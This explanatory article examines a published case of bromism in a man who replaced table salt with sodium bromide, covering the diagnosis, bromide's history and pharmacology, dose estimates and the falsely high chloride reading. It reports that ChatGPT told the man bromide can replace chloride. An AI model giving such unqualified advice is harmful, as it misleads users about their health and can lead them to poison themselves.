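# How doctors diagnosed bromide poisoning in a Seattle man who replaced table salt after consulting ChatGPT

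## The patient and the published accounts of the case

Bromism is poisoning by bromide, which is chemically similar to the chloride in table salt. It was common in the early twentieth century, when many over-the-counter medicines contained bromide, but doctors now rarely see it. In August 2025 the doctors Audrey Eichenberger, Stephen Thielke and Adam Van Buskirk described a new case in a medical journal article, *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*. After consulting ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, a 60-year-old man had eaten sodium bromide in place of table salt for three months. He then came to hospital believing that his neighbour was poisoning him. Nearly everything publicly known about the man comes from this case report, which many journalists have retold with varying care.

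### What the doctors learned, and when

The man told staff in the emergency department about his neighbour. He had no psychiatric or medical history and reported taking no medicines or supplements. His vital signs and physical examination, including the neurological part, were normal. His blood results were odd, partly because the chloride reading was too high to fit with the rest. The doctors admitted him to a bed with continuous heart monitoring so they could track and correct his levels of electrolytes, the charged particles dissolved in the blood.

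On admission, he also told staff that he kept to several dietary restrictions and distilled his own water at home. He was very thirsty but distrusted the water they offered him, which was consistent with his fear of poison. His thirst had no obvious explanation at first, but it later turned out to fit bromism.

The doctors considered many possible causes, including heavy metals, and called Poison Control, the American advice service for poisonings. Based on the blood results and that call, they decided that bromism was the most likely cause. According to Eichenberger and colleagues, the man had still not mentioned bromide.

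Within the first 24 hours, his paranoia grew and he began to hear and see things that were not there. When he tried to escape, the doctors placed him on an involuntary hold, which legally detains a patient for psychiatric evaluation and treatment without consent, and gave him an antipsychotic drug. After intravenous fluids stabilized his blood chemistry, they moved him to the psychiatric ward.

He told his doctors about the salt only after he had improved. He had read about the harms of sodium chloride and was surprised that the literature dealt only with reducing sodium. He had studied nutrition in college, and he decided to experiment on himself by cutting out chloride instead. He bought sodium bromide online after reading in ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride. He spent three weeks in the hospital. He was off the antipsychotic when he left and was still stable at a check-up two weeks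 later.

Some retellings differ from the case report. In the report, laboratory results first raised the suspicion of bromism, and the man's account then supported it. A December 2025 commentary in Psychiatric Times reverses this order, saying that the blood results "did not signal bromism until his protracted exposure to bromine became known". That would mean the diagnosis started from the word of a man just emerging from psychosis. 404 Media's *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT* says he was hallucinating on arrival, about a day too early. Popular Science's *Man develops psychosis following ChatGPT's salt-free diet* says the involuntary hold lasted three weeks, but that was the length of his whole stay, and the case report does not say how long the hold lasted.

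The patient's location in Seattle seems to be an inference, though a reasonable one. The body of the case report names neither the hospital nor the city. Health Tech World's *Journal warns against using ChatGPT for health* (2025) mentions that the report's authors work at the University of Washington in Seattle, which is presumably why reporters placed the patient there.

### Salts, ions and blood tests

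An ion is an atom, or a small group of atoms, that carries an electric charge because it has lost or gained electrons. A sodium atom readily loses one electron and becomes a positive ion, while a chlorine atom gains one and becomes a negative ion called chloride. A salt is a compound of positive and negative ions whose charges cancel. Table salt is sodium chloride, with one sodium ion for each chloride ion. When it dissolves, in soup or in blood, the ions separate and move independently.

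Bromine sits directly below chlorine in the periodic table. *Unexplained Bromide Toxicity Presenting as Hyperchloremia and a Negative Anion Gap*, a case report about an 82-year-old man, describes the pure element as a deep red liquid used in dyes and flame retardants. Bromine's ion, bromide, has the same single negative charge as chloride and is close to it in size. Sodium bromide has the same structure as table salt, with bromide in place of chloride. It has industrial uses, and MDedge reports that doctors still occasionally prescribe it for epilepsy that resists less toxic drugs.

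The man correctly understood from the nutrition literature that health advice on salt focuses on sodium, because too much of it raises blood pressure. The usual substitute, according to the systematic review *Knowledge, attitudes, and behaviours related to reduced-sodium salt*, replaces some of the sodium chloride with another compound, most often potassium chloride. This lowers the sodium and keeps the chloride. The man instead kept the sodium and removed the chloride, about which he had found no warnings.

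Laboratories print a blood result beside a reference range, which usually covers the middle 95 per cent of healthy people's results. Ranges vary with the laboratory and the method. For bromide, Eichenberger and colleagues give 0.9 to 7.3 mg/L, while the case report on the 82-year-old gives 3.2 to 5.6 mg/L. A result outside the range is unusual but not necessarily dangerous. The European Food Safety Authority's opinion *Risks to human and animal health from the presence of bromide* describes infants who developed skin eruptions or other ill effects during bromide treatment for seizures. Their blood levels ran from 890 to 1230 mg/L, more than a hundred times the top of either range.

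Milligrams per litre (mg/L) measures the weight of a substance in a litre of fluid, while millimoles per litre (mmol/L) measures the number of particles, with one millimole being about 6 × 10²⁰ of them. Dividing a figure in mg/L by the weight of a millimole, which is 35.5 mg for chloride and 79.9 mg for bromide, converts it to mmol/L. The man's bromide level of 1700 mg/L was therefore about 21 mmol/L. The number of particles is more useful than their weight when electric charge matters, because a bromide ion weighs more than twice as much as a chloride ion but carries the same charge. Some of his results are in milliequivalents per litre (mEq/L), which measures the number of charges and equals mmol/L for ions with a single charge.

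Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality. A person with psychosis may have hallucinations, such as hearing voices when nobody is speaking, or delusions, meaning beliefs that the person will not give up even when the facts plainly contradict them. Dolan (2025) notes in *His psychosis was a mystery—until doctors learned about ChatGPT's health advice* that psychosis is a symptom, not a diagnosis. Schizophrenia, severe depression, infections and toxic substances can all cause it. The man's belief that his neighbour was poisoning him looked like a textbook delusion of persecution, but he did have a poison in his body and was wrong about where it came from.

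### When it happened and when it appeared in print

The case report came out on 5 August 2025 in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*, a peer-reviewed, open-access journal that the American College of Physicians publishes jointly with the American Heart Association. 404 Media credited the article to the much better-known *Annals of Internal Medicine*, which is a separate journal. Nicoletta Lanese covered the case at the time in Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*.

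Live Science covered the case again exactly a year later, on 5 August 2026, in Kamal Nahas's *Man who consulted ChatGPT about cutting out table salt ended up hospitalized*, part of a series on puzzling medical cases called "Diagnostic dilemma". The citation at the end wrongly dates the case report to 2026. According to a note in the same article, Live Science first covered the case when the report was published in 2025. Lanese had written that the report appeared on "Tuesday (Aug. 5)", and 5 August was a Tuesday in 2025 but a Wednesday in 2026. The volume number in Nahas's citation, 4, also fits 2025. The journal opened for submissions in December 2021, according to *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases now accepting submissions* (ACP, 2021), and at one volume a year from 2022, the fourth belongs to 2025.

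Two articles from 2026 describe the man in the 2025 case report, not a second patient, though anyone who first read the story that year could easily take it for a new case. On 6 August, the Ukrainian outlet Focus ran Kovalenko (2026) in its science section under the headline *Совет ChatGPT довел 60-летнего мужчину до психоза и галлюцинаций* ("ChatGPT's advice drove a 60-year-old man to psychosis and hallucinations"). Illingworth's *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* followed in October.

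The man's admission date has not been published, and the body of the case report gives no year for his illness or admission. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI systems, lists the case as *Incident 1166*, dated 5 August 2025. According to an editor's note there, this is the publication date, and the report's authors place the hospital stay in 2024.

The doctors' report gives a clue to when the man came to hospital. They write that, going by the timeline, he used either ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. GPT-3.5 was the chatbot's default model from its release in late 2022 until 18 July 2024, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-4o mini, according to Android Authority's *ChatGPT's free tier just got its biggest upgrade since 2022* (2024). He ate sodium bromide for three months before he came to hospital, so he can hardly have arrived before early 2023. If he used GPT-3.5 and began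 eating the bromide soon afterwards, he arrived by about October 2024. If he used GPT-4, he could have arrived later, because it stayed available to paying users for longer.

The doctors' own experiment may narrow the date of admission further. After hearing the man's story, they asked ChatGPT 3.5 about replacing chloride. If they used the ordinary chatbot, they must have done so before 18 July 2024, when the chatbot switched models, and the man was in hospital before then. This is uncertain because Digital Trends reported that developers could still reach the old model through OpenAI's programming interface after the switch, and the doctors do not say which route they used. The article's permanent identifier also contains the number 2024, probably the year of submission. An admission in the first half of 2024 would fit all of this evidence, and one in 2023 would fit everything except the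 database's note.

Either way, the man used an early-generation chatbot. Lanese gave the model versions in 2025. Nahas omitted them in 2026, two years after GPT-3.5 was removed from ChatGPT, so readers of the later article cannot tell that the advice came from such old software.

The AI Incident Database's copy of the case report omits the table of laboratory results and the list of references, and the editors refer readers to the journal for both. A repost on a Kazakh news portal, El.kz's *Case of bromism influenced by use of AI* (2025), omits them too. The main laboratory values still appear in the text. The missing references matter more, because the doctors cite their sources by number and readers of either copy can't tell which source supports a claim.

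### What one patient can show

A case report is an account by clinicians of a single patient's symptoms, test results, treatment and outcome. Doctors have long used such reports to spot problems early. The review *The clinical case report* lists merits that include detecting novelties, generating hypotheses and monitoring drugs for unexpected harm. The limitations it lists include publication bias and the inability to generalise or establish cause and effect. George Washington University's *Study Design 101* similarly says that case reports should be used to explore and infer, and that if several of them suggest the same conclusion, a study comparing patients with controls might come next.

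The case is subject to publication bias, because doctors write up a patient who ate sodium bromide but not someone who asked a chatbot the same question and kept using table salt. One published case therefore cannot show how often chatbots lead people to poison themselves, since it provides neither the number of similar cases nor the number of people who asked.

The rule against causal conclusions concerns whether an exposure causes an illness in people generally, which a single case cannot show. A case report can still assess what made one patient ill. Under *The CARE reporting guideline for writing clinical case report articles*, a standard checklist from the EQUATOR Network, authors should explain the reasons for their conclusions, "including assessment of cause and effect". Bromide's toxicity was well established long before this man fell ill, so his doctors had to determine only whether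 it explained his illness. They based that judgement on his blood level, a recognisable set of symptoms and his recovery.

The same checklist suggests that patients share their own perspective where appropriate. The case report gives the man's account only in his doctors' paraphrase. This matters little for the sodium bromide, because the laboratory found bromide in his blood, but much more for ChatGPT's part, which depends on his memory, after a psychosis, of a conversation whose text his doctors never saw.

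## What bromism is and how bromide builds up in the body

Bromism develops when a person takes in bromide faster than the kidneys remove it, usually over weeks, months or years. A single large dose rarely causes it. Bromide salts irritate the stomach, so someone who swallows a lot at once tends to vomit. In rats and mice, the single dose that kills half the animals is above 3,000 mg per kilogram of body weight, according to *Risks to human and animal health from the presence of bromide*, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) opinion of January 2025. Much smaller amounts are more dangerous if a person eats them every day, because most of one day's bromide is still in the body the next day.

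### Mental, neurological and skin signs

Mild bromism looks like ordinary tiredness, with drowsiness and poor concentration. The SAS Centre, a British specialist laboratory service, lists lethargy as the usual sign but says some patients first see a doctor because of delirium, delusions or hallucinations. Delirium is a disturbance of attention and awareness that comes on quickly, fluctuates, and has a physical cause such as an infection or a poison. Other patients become irritable, depressed or forgetful, or stop looking after themselves, and some develop a psychosis that resembles schizophrenia.

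The neurological signs include tremor, slurred speech, abnormal eye movements and ataxia (clumsy, unsteady movement). Reflexes may weaken. In severe cases the patient falls into a coma and can die.

Bromide can cause a rash that looks like acne, and sometimes raised lumps of inflamed tissue. Doctors call these skin changes bromoderma. An 1883 note, *The Bromides*, lists "acne on face and forehead" among the effects of long use, along with foul breath, breathlessness and "feebleness of mind". Patients may also lose their appetite and become underweight.

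The man in the case report had signs of all three kinds. He had psychosis, and he later told his doctors about slight ataxia, new facial acne and new cherry angiomas, which are small, harmless red growths made of blood vessels.

No single blood level of bromide separates safe from toxic. EFSA cites one source that puts the toxic range above 500 mg/L, another that puts it from 700 mg/L, and a third that gives 959 mg/L as the level at which bromism is expected. Death becomes possible above 2,000 or about 3,200 mg/L, depending on the source. The man's level of 1,700 mg/L was above all three toxic thresholds and below both lethal ones. Two people with the same level can differ greatly in how ill they are, because age, kidney function and length of exposure also matter.

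Some published bromide levels are hard to believe. EFSA's summary of earlier case reports includes an adult who survived a level of 12,224 mg/L, or 153 mmol/L. Chloride and bromide together normally come to only about 110 mmol/L in the blood, so a unit error at some point seems more likely than a true level that high.

### Bromide as a medicine

Charles Locock, an obstetrician to Queen Victoria, used bromide in 1857 to treat young women whose seizures came with their menstrual periods. *Bromide*, a review for veterinarians (Gouveia, Mandigers and Cherubini, 2024), calls it the first effective drug against epileptic seizures. It remained the only one until 1912, when doctors discovered that phenobarbital also worked and was less sedating.

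Doctors soon gave bromide for much more than epilepsy. In a talk summarized in *The Abuse and Use of Bromides* (1877), the New York physician E. Q. Seguin complained that colleagues had tried bromide on "an almost endless list of diseases and symptoms", mostly for its quieting effect. Seguin already used the word bromism, which he defined as intoxication by the bromides.

Bromism was hard to tell apart from the illness that bromide was meant to treat. Bailey's 1870 letter from Knoxville, Tennessee, *Temporary Insanity, from the Use of Bromide of Potassium*, describes a man with epilepsy who took twenty grains of potassium bromide two or three times a day (about 2.6 to 3.9 g daily) in the summer of 1867 and became insane while taking it. His first doctor blamed the epilepsy and excitement over local politics and religion, but Bailey came to suspect the bromide. The letter is weak evidence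 by itself, because epilepsy can also disturb the mind, but it shows how easily a doctor could miss bromide as the cause even after prescribing it.

Patients could also buy bromide without seeing a doctor. Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) mentions Dr Miles' Nervine, an 1884 remedy for "nerves", and Bromo-Seltzer, sold from 1888 and popular for headaches and hangovers. The products were so familiar that "bromide" came to mean a soothing cliché. An old Time article describes bromide intoxication as "comparatively frequent" because so many people took bromides on their own and so many doctors prescribed them. According to the article, two Galveston doctors, Titus Harris and Abe Hauser, found that intoxication began once bromide had displaced about 30 per cent of the body's salt.

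The case report repeats an estimate that bromism contributed to up to 8 per cent of psychiatric admissions in the early twentieth century. *Unexplained Bromide Toxicity Presenting as Hyperchloremia and a Negative Anion Gap* gives the same percentage, but for the share of patients who had raised bromide in their blood. Psychiatric Times puts bromism's share at 1 to 10 per cent and warns that well-documented figures are hard to find.

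A raised level does not prove that bromide made someone ill. In a Dutch experiment from the early 1980s, healthy volunteers took 1 mg of bromide per kilogram of body weight daily for about eight weeks. Their levels rose to between 66 and 78 mg/L, roughly ten times the top of the reference range in the man's case report, but the researchers found no change in their health. People also took bromide for insomnia, anxiety and hysteria, so those who would have entered a psychiatric hospital anyway were more likely than most to have it in their blood. If 8 per cent is the share of patients with raised levels, bromide caused the illness in a smaller share, which nobody can now work out.

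The US Food and Drug Administration removed bromide from medicines between 1975 and 1989, and Bromo-Seltzer lost its bromide in 1975. Bromism then became rare. Vets still give bromide to dogs with epilepsy, and many human medicines are bromide salts, though most contain very little. According to *Unexplained Bromide Toxicity*, a typical daily dose of the cough medicine dextromethorphan supplies about 28 mg of bromide, and an asthma inhaler such as ipratropium supplies a few thousandths of a milligram. People who get bromism today have usually taken far more than the normal dose of a product or found another source of bromide, often online.

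### How bromide acts on nerve cells

In an 1877 talk, Seguin described two theories of how bromide works. Some physiologists thought it narrowed the small arteries and so reduced the blood supply to the brain, while others thought it acted directly on nervous tissue. Both groups agreed that it made the nervous system less excitable.

The modern explanation is a version of the second view. A resting nerve cell is electrically negative on the inside compared with the outside, and it fires when this difference shrinks far enough. GABA (gamma-aminobutyric acid), the brain's main inhibitory messenger, opens channels in the cell's membrane that let in chloride. This makes the inside more negative and the cell harder to fire.

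Bromide can pass through the same channels more easily than chloride. When bromide replaces some of the chloride around the cell, more negative charge should therefore enter each time the channels open, and the same amount of GABA then inhibits the cell more strongly. This would also explain why bromide and phenobarbital work well together, because phenobarbital increases the flow through these channels.

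Gouveia and colleagues write cautiously that bromide's action "seems related" to its movement through chloride channels. They also cite work in which bromide did not affect how nerve cells release, bind, transport or break down GABA. That result fits the channel explanation, in which bromide changes what flows through the open channel and leaves the GABA system itself untouched. Still, it is probably best to treat the explanation as a good working account, not a settled one.

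This explanation also accounts for sedation much better than psychosis. Stronger inhibition should make a person drowsy and less prone to seizures, and bromide does both. It is less clear why it would make someone agitated, paranoid and prone to hallucinations. Inhibition may affect some circuits more than others, but that is a guess. The evidence linking bromide to psychosis comes from a long series of patients, and doctors accepted the link well before anyone knew about GABA.

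Bromide has to reach the brain to have these effects, and it gets there with some delay. Chloride enters the fluid around the brain more readily than bromide does, and a tissue called the choroid plexus actively pumps bromide out. Large amounts of bromide can overwhelm this pump. In dogs that took bromide for almost four months, the bromide level in the fluid settled at 77 per cent of the level in the blood. In rats, bromide took longer to level off in the brain than in the blood.

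### Why bromide stays in the body for weeks

EFSA's main figures for humans come from an experiment in which Vaiseman and colleagues gave healthy adults a single dose of 30 mg of sodium bromide per kilogram of body weight, then tracked the bromide in their blood.

The volunteers absorbed about 96 per cent of it. *Safety of mineral salt containing potassium and magnesium as a novel food*, another EFSA opinion, explains that bromide passes readily from the gut into the body without active transport. The case report on the 82-year-old, *Unexplained Bromide Toxicity*, wrongly claims that the gut absorbs only trace amounts. That may be true of some poorly absorbed drugs in its table, but not of a dissolved salt such as sodium bromide.

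After absorption, bromide spreads through the water outside the body's cells. In the experiment, bromide's distribution volume was 0.408 litres per kilogram of body weight. This is the volume of fluid that would hold all the bromide in the body at the concentration found in the blood. For a 70 kg man, it is about 29 litres, so the amount of bromide in his body, in milligrams, is about 29 times his blood level in mg/L.

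The body does not break bromide down, because it is a single ion. Bromide leaves slowly, almost entirely in the urine. After the volunteers swallowed their dose, the half-life (the time it takes for the amount in the body to fall by half) was 285.6 hours, or about 12 days. When they received bromide by vein, it was somewhat shorter, at 9.4 days. With a half-life of 12 days, about 94 per cent of the bromide in the body remains after one day.

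Clearance, another measure of the same process, is the volume of fluid from which the body removes all the bromide in a day. In this experiment it was 26 mL per kilogram, or about 1.8 litres for a 70 kg man. A healthy adult's kidneys filter roughly 180 litres of fluid from the blood every day. If they excreted all the bromide in that fluid, the body would lose its bromide within hours, but they reabsorb about 99 per cent of it.

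The kidneys remove a fixed fraction of the body's bromide each day, so they excrete more as the level rises. If a person eats the same amount every day, the level rises until the kidneys excrete as much as the person eats. It then stays constant, which pharmacologists call a steady state. Because bromide has a half-life of 12 days, the level gets halfway to the steady state in 12 days, three-quarters of the way in 24 days, and almost all the way in two months. The body then holds roughly 16 or 17 days' worth of intake, so a daily dose that has little effect on the first day can be toxic by the second month.

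The results of another human experiment agree with the theory. Braam and colleagues gave volunteers small daily amounts of potassium bromide for 20 weeks, and the volunteers' blood bromide levels stopped rising after six to ten weeks. Three months would have been long enough for the man's level to stop rising too, provided that his kidneys removed bromide at a similar rate.

### Chloride, sodium and the kidneys

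They may not have, because of what he was trying to do. The kidneys reabsorb bromide and chloride by the same route, and the two ions compete for it. When a person eats plenty of chloride, more bromide loses the competition and ends up in the urine. When chloride is scarce, the kidneys hold on to more bromide. By replacing table salt with sodium bromide, the man was adding the poison and cutting back on the substance that helps to remove it. (Doctors use this competition in treatment, when they give salt water by vein.)

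In dogs, eating less salt can greatly slow the removal of bromide from the body. In one experiment, researchers fed beagles three diets with different amounts of salt and gave each dog one dose of bromide. The half-life was 69 days on the diet with the least salt and 24 days on the one with the most. Separately, an epileptic Tibetan mastiff on long-term bromide could barely walk without falling after its owner switched it to a food with about half as much chloride. Its blood bromide level had risen from 1,500 to 2,800 mg/L, and it returned to 1,500 mg/L after a vet lowered the dose by 15 per cent.

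In a 13-week experiment by van Logten and colleagues, sodium bromide was more toxic to rats that ate less chloride. The normal diet had 8 g of chloride per kilogram of food, and the low-chloride diet had 1 g. The highest dose without a harmful effect was 84 mg of bromide per kilogram of body weight a day on the normal diet, but only 8.8 mg on the low-chloride diet. At 140 mg per kilogram a day, six of the low-chloride rats died, whereas rats on the normal diet survived more than twice that dose.

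The limit appears to be about ten times lower on the low-chloride diet, but the experiment could not measure the difference exactly. The researchers tested doses about four times apart, so the real limit lay somewhere between 84 and 337 mg on the normal diet and between 8.8 and 35 mg on the low-chloride one. The factor could be as small as two or three, or much larger than ten. Measurements from the rats' organs support a factor near ten. At the two highest doses on each diet, bromide had replaced about a quarter of the chloride in the brain and half of that in the kidneys, even though the low-chloride rats ate only about a tenth as much bromide. These rats seem to have kept more of the bromide they ate, rather than being more sensitive to it.

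It is doubtful, though, that the man needed only a tenth of the dose that would poison someone on a normal diet, because sodium, and not only chloride, seems to help the kidneys get rid of bromide. In another rat experiment, Pavelka and colleagues found that bromide's half-life was 325 hours when the animals ate little sodium and 104 hours when they ate almost four times as much. It did not matter whether the sodium came with chloride, bicarbonate or one of two other negative ions. An effect of sodium is plausible because the amount of chloride the kidneys excrete is tied to the amount of sodium they excrete, and they handle bromide much as they handle chloride.

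It also makes some of the evidence for chloride ambiguous. The beagles with the most chloride in their food also had the most sodium, so either could have shortened the half-life. The same may be true of van Logten's rats, since the usual way to lower chloride in a diet is to leave out table salt. Pavelka's experiment had only five rats per group, but it was the one designed to separate the effects of sodium and chloride.

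The man still ate sodium, because sodium bromide contains it, but he may have eaten less than before. Sodium makes up 39 per cent of the weight of table salt but only 22 per cent of that of sodium bromide, so replacing one with the other gram for gram provides a little over half as much sodium. He also kept to a very restrictive vegetarian diet, and his doctors thought he had become depleted in chloride. His kidneys probably cleared bromide more slowly than those of a healthy volunteer, but not as slowly as those of a rat on a salt-free diet, whose clearance was about an eighth of normal.

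### How much sodium bromide he may have eaten

The case report does not give the man's daily dose, but his blood level allows a rough estimate. At the plateau, intake equals excretion, and excretion is clearance multiplied by the blood level:

daily intake = 0.026 L/kg per day × 1,700 mg/L ≈ 44 mg/kg per day

His weight is unknown, but for a 70 kg man this would be about 3.1 g of bromide a day. Sodium bromide weighs 1.29 times as much as the bromide in it, so he would have been eating about 4 g of the salt, less than a level teaspoon. That is a believable amount for someone who seasoned his food with it.

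The calculation assumes that his bromide level had reached its plateau. Three months is about 90 days, or seven and a half half-lives of 12 days each. That would have brought him to more than 99 per cent of the plateau, so the assumption hardly affects the result.

People whose dose is known provide a better test of this arithmetic. Sangster and colleagues, the Dutch group that ran the 1 mg/kg experiment, gave other volunteers 4 or 9 mg/kg of bromide a day. The clearance formula predicts a level of 346 mg/L for 9 mg/kg. In their 1983 study, men on this dose reached 344 mg/L after 12 weeks and women reached 394 mg/L. But when the group repeated the experiment in 1986 with only women, the average was 638 mg/L. The table lists their results and the daily intake each would imply for a person at 1,700 mg/L, if the level rises in proportion to the dose.

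| Volunteers | Daily bromide (mg/kg) | Level at the end (mg/L) | Implied intake at 1,700 mg/L (mg/kg a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, 1982 | 1 | 66 | 26 |
| Women, 1982 | 1 | 78 | 22 |
| Men, 1983 | 4 | 171 | 40 |
| Women, 1983 | 4 | 244 | 28 |
| Men, 1983 | 9 | 344 | 44 |
| Women, 1983 | 9 | 394 | 39 |
| Women, 1986 | 4 | 257 | 26 |
| Women, 1986 | 9 | 638 | 24 |

The implied intakes run from 22 to 44 mg/kg a day, or about 2 to 4 g of sodium bromide for a 70 kg man, so the first estimate is at the top of the range. Nobody has explained why the volunteers in 1986 had so much more bromide in their blood than those in 1983, though a difference in salt intake is an obvious possibility. In another single-dose experiment, Miller and Kornhauser found a clearance of only 16.8 mL/kg a day, which would lower the estimate for the man to about 2.6 g.

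If his diet slowed his clearance further, he needed even less sodium bromide to reach the same level. At half the clearance in Vaiseman's experiment, the half-life would be about three weeks, and he would have needed about 2.1 g a day. At an eighth of the clearance in that experiment, as in the rats on a salt-free diet, his bromide level would have been only halfway to its plateau after 90 days, and about 1 g a day would have been enough. A 70 kg man with 1,700 mg/L of bromide in his blood has about 49 g in his body, so even if he had excreted none for three months, he must have eaten at least about 0.7 g of sodium bromide a day.

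Other errors could make the estimate too high or too low. The body of the case report does not give the time of the blood sample for the bromide test. If the doctors took it after starting him on fluids, his level was higher on arrival, and he had been eating more bromide than estimated. If he weighed less than 70 kg, which is possible on such a restrictive diet, he ate proportionally less. He may also have used more on some days than on others. An intake of 1 to 4 g a day seems reasonable, with the upper half of that range more likely unless his diet had a very large effect on his kidneys.

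The same figures give a rough idea of when he became poisoned. On 4 g a day with normal clearance, his bromide level would have passed 959 mg/L, the highest of the three toxic thresholds, after about two weeks. With the slowest clearance considered here, it would have taken about six weeks. In either case, the level would have been toxic for many weeks before he came to hospital.

The dose was unremarkable by historical standards. Doctors who prescribed bromide usually gave up to 6 g a day, although some gave as much as 31 g. The epileptic man in Knoxville took 1.7 to 2.6 g of bromide a day, taken as potassium bromide, close to the estimates for the man in the case report.

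This intake was far above the modern safety limit. EFSA's tolerable daily intake, the amount it considers safe to eat every day for life, is 0.4 mg of bromide per kilogram of body weight, or 28 mg for a 70 kg man. An intake of 44 mg/kg is 110 times that limit, and even the minimum of 0.7 g of sodium bromide a day is about 19 times the limit for a 70 kg man. An ordinary diet supplies less than 10 mg of bromide a day, mostly from foods such as grains, nuts and fish.

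EFSA set its limit to guard against thyroid effects, so these multiples don't measure how likely he was to become psychotic. Bromide interferes with the thyroid's uptake of iodine, and a shortage of thyroid hormone during pregnancy can harm the child's developing brain. EFSA's scientists took a dose of 40 mg/kg a day, derived from falls in thyroid hormone in rats, and divided it by 100 to allow for differences between species and between people, and for gaps in the data. This makes the limit cautious for everyone, including pregnant women.

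The Dutch volunteers are a better guide to the risk of bromism. None of those who took 9 mg/kg a day, more than 20 times EFSA's limit, became seriously ill. Several had nausea, which in the 1983 study stopped when they took the capsules with food. Recordings of their brain activity showed small changes. A few volunteers felt sleepy or found it hard to concentrate, but bromide may not have been the cause, because more of them were taking 4 mg/kg than 9 mg/kg. The man's bromide level was about three to five times the averages in the 9 mg/kg groups.

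## Why the blood test reported too much chloride

A routine blood panel does not measure bromide, so the man's first results could show it only indirectly. They showed chloride at 126 mmol/L, well above the normal range of 98 to 108. His doctors concluded that this was pseudohyperchloremia, a falsely high chloride reading that occurs when the test responds to something other than chloride.

The chloride figure looked wrong because it did not fit the two results beside it. His sodium was normal at 141 mmol/L, and his bicarbonate, an ion that neutralizes acid in the blood, was high at 36. Doctors combine these three numbers into the anion gap (anions are negative ions), which is sodium minus the sum of chloride and bicarbonate:

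anion gap = 141 − (126 + 36) = −21 mEq/L

The anion gap is normally positive. *Mastering blood gas interpretation*, a guide for primary care, puts it at 8 to 12. Laakman, Fleishhacker and Krasowski (2022), in *Data on the clinical, analytical, and laboratory factors associated with negative anion gaps*, give about 8 to 16, depending on the laboratory's method and the patients. In 12 years of results from the University of Iowa's hospital, they found a negative gap in only 133 of 2.84 million serum and plasma samples, or about one in 21,000. They attributed nearly half of these to errors such as contaminated samples, and none to bromism.

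### Why blood is never "too negatively charged"

Blood as a whole is electrically neutral, because even a tiny imbalance of charge creates forces strong enough to pull the ions back together. The gap exists only because the formula leaves out most kinds of ion. It omits the positive ions potassium, calcium and magnesium, and the negative ions phosphate, lactate and above all albumin, the main protein in blood plasma. The gap is the surplus of omitted negative charges over omitted positive ones, normally about 10 mEq/L.

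A gap of −21 therefore means that either the omitted positive charges outnumber the omitted negative ones by 21 mEq/L, or at least one of the three measurements is wrong. Potassium, calcium and magnesium normally add up to only about 10 mEq/L, so even someone with no albumin, phosphate or lactate would have a gap of about −10. A faulty measurement is a much more likely explanation.

The man's bromide came with an equal number of sodium ions, so it added no net charge to his blood. The August 2026 account in Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* series incorrectly explains the result by saying that his blood "was too negatively charged overall", probably because a negatively charged poison had built up too fast for his body to compensate. A real surplus of 21 mmol of negative charge in each litre of blood would be about 2,000 coulombs, roughly a hundred times what an ordinary lightning flash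 carries. A negative poison that the chloride test missed would also raise the gap, because it would add to the negative ions that the formula leaves out. The article correctly adds that the test had detected another ion as chloride.

### Why a real chloride of 126 would not fit

Electrical neutrality also limits how high his chloride could have been. His sodium was 141, so his chloride, bicarbonate and anion gap had to add up to 141. If his chloride had really been 126, the other two would have totaled only 15, and with a gap of 8 his bicarbonate would have been about 7.

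True hyperchloremia often occurs with low bicarbonate and a normal anion gap. In early chronic kidney disease, bicarbonate falls, chloride rises to replace it, and the gap stays normal, according to *Metabolic Acidosis in Patients with Chronic Kidney Disease*. Diarrhea can have the same effect because the gut loses bicarbonate. Dehydration can raise chloride without lowering bicarbonate, but it usually also raises sodium. The man's bicarbonate was high and his sodium was normal.

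The bicarbonate reading might also have been wrong. Woody, Turley and Brewster (1990) found that bromide falsely raised bicarbonate as well as chloride on some automated analysers. But a venous blood gas test also gave the man's bicarbonate as 35 mEq/L. Blood gas machines normally calculate bicarbonate from the blood's pH and carbon dioxide pressure, neither of which bromide should affect, and his values (7.35 and 64 mm Hg) do give about 35. If his bicarbonate had really been 7 mEq/L, that much carbon dioxide would have put his pH near 6.7, which people rarely survive, yet his vital signs were normal.

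### How the electrode responds to bromide

The hospital's laboratory, like most, measured chloride with an ion-selective electrode, a sensor whose membrane ideally admits only one kind of ion. As chloride ions move between the sample and the membrane, a small voltage develops. The machine compares it with the steady voltage of a reference electrode, then uses the Nernst equation to convert the result into a concentration. *Evaluation of the Jokoo-ION 150 AC* (Farré, Biosca and Galimany, 1990) gives the ideal response as 59 millivolts for every tenfold change in the concentration of an ion with a single charge. At that rate, chloride levels of 100 and 126 mmol/L produce voltages only about 6 millivolts apart.

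The laboratory calibrates the machine with solutions that contain known amounts of chloride. Farré and colleagues used solutions of 100 and 120 mmol/L. If another ion in a patient's blood changes the voltage, the machine reports that change as chloride too.

Bromide changes the voltage more than the same amount of chloride does. Most chloride electrodes have a membrane containing a quaternary ammonium salt, an oily compound whose positive ions attract negative ones. A negative ion has to shed some of the water molecules around it to enter the membrane. Bromide is slightly larger than chloride and holds its water less tightly, so it enters more easily. Sodium and potassium electrodes are more selective. They use crown ethers, ring-shaped molecules that fit an ion of a particular size, according to *Two cases of chronic bromvalerylurea intoxication diagnosed from pseudo-hyperclemia* (Tsuda,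 Umeki and colleagues, 2024). Doctors therefore had little reason to doubt the man's sodium result.

A simple equation describes the error:

reported chloride = true chloride + *k* × bromide

Here *k* is the number of chloride ions the electrode registers for each bromide ion. In healthy people, the error is too small to notice. The upper limit of the bromide reference range in the man's case report is 7.3 mg/L, or 0.09 mmol/L. That much bromide would raise the chloride reading by less than 0.5 mmol/L even if *k* were 5.

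Bromide makes the gap too low only when *k* is above 1, meaning that the electrode registers each bromide ion as more than one chloride ion. If *k* were 1, the electrode would report the total of chloride and bromide, and the gap would be normal because the two ions carry the same charge. If *k* were 0, the electrode would not detect the bromide, and the man's gap would have been 21 mEq/L too high.

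### Estimating his true chloride

Neutrality allows a rough reconstruction of how much chloride the man really had. His sodium must equal the sum of his chloride, bicarbonate, bromide and true gap, which is the gap that accurate measurements of all four ions would give:

141 = chloride + 36 + 21 + true gap

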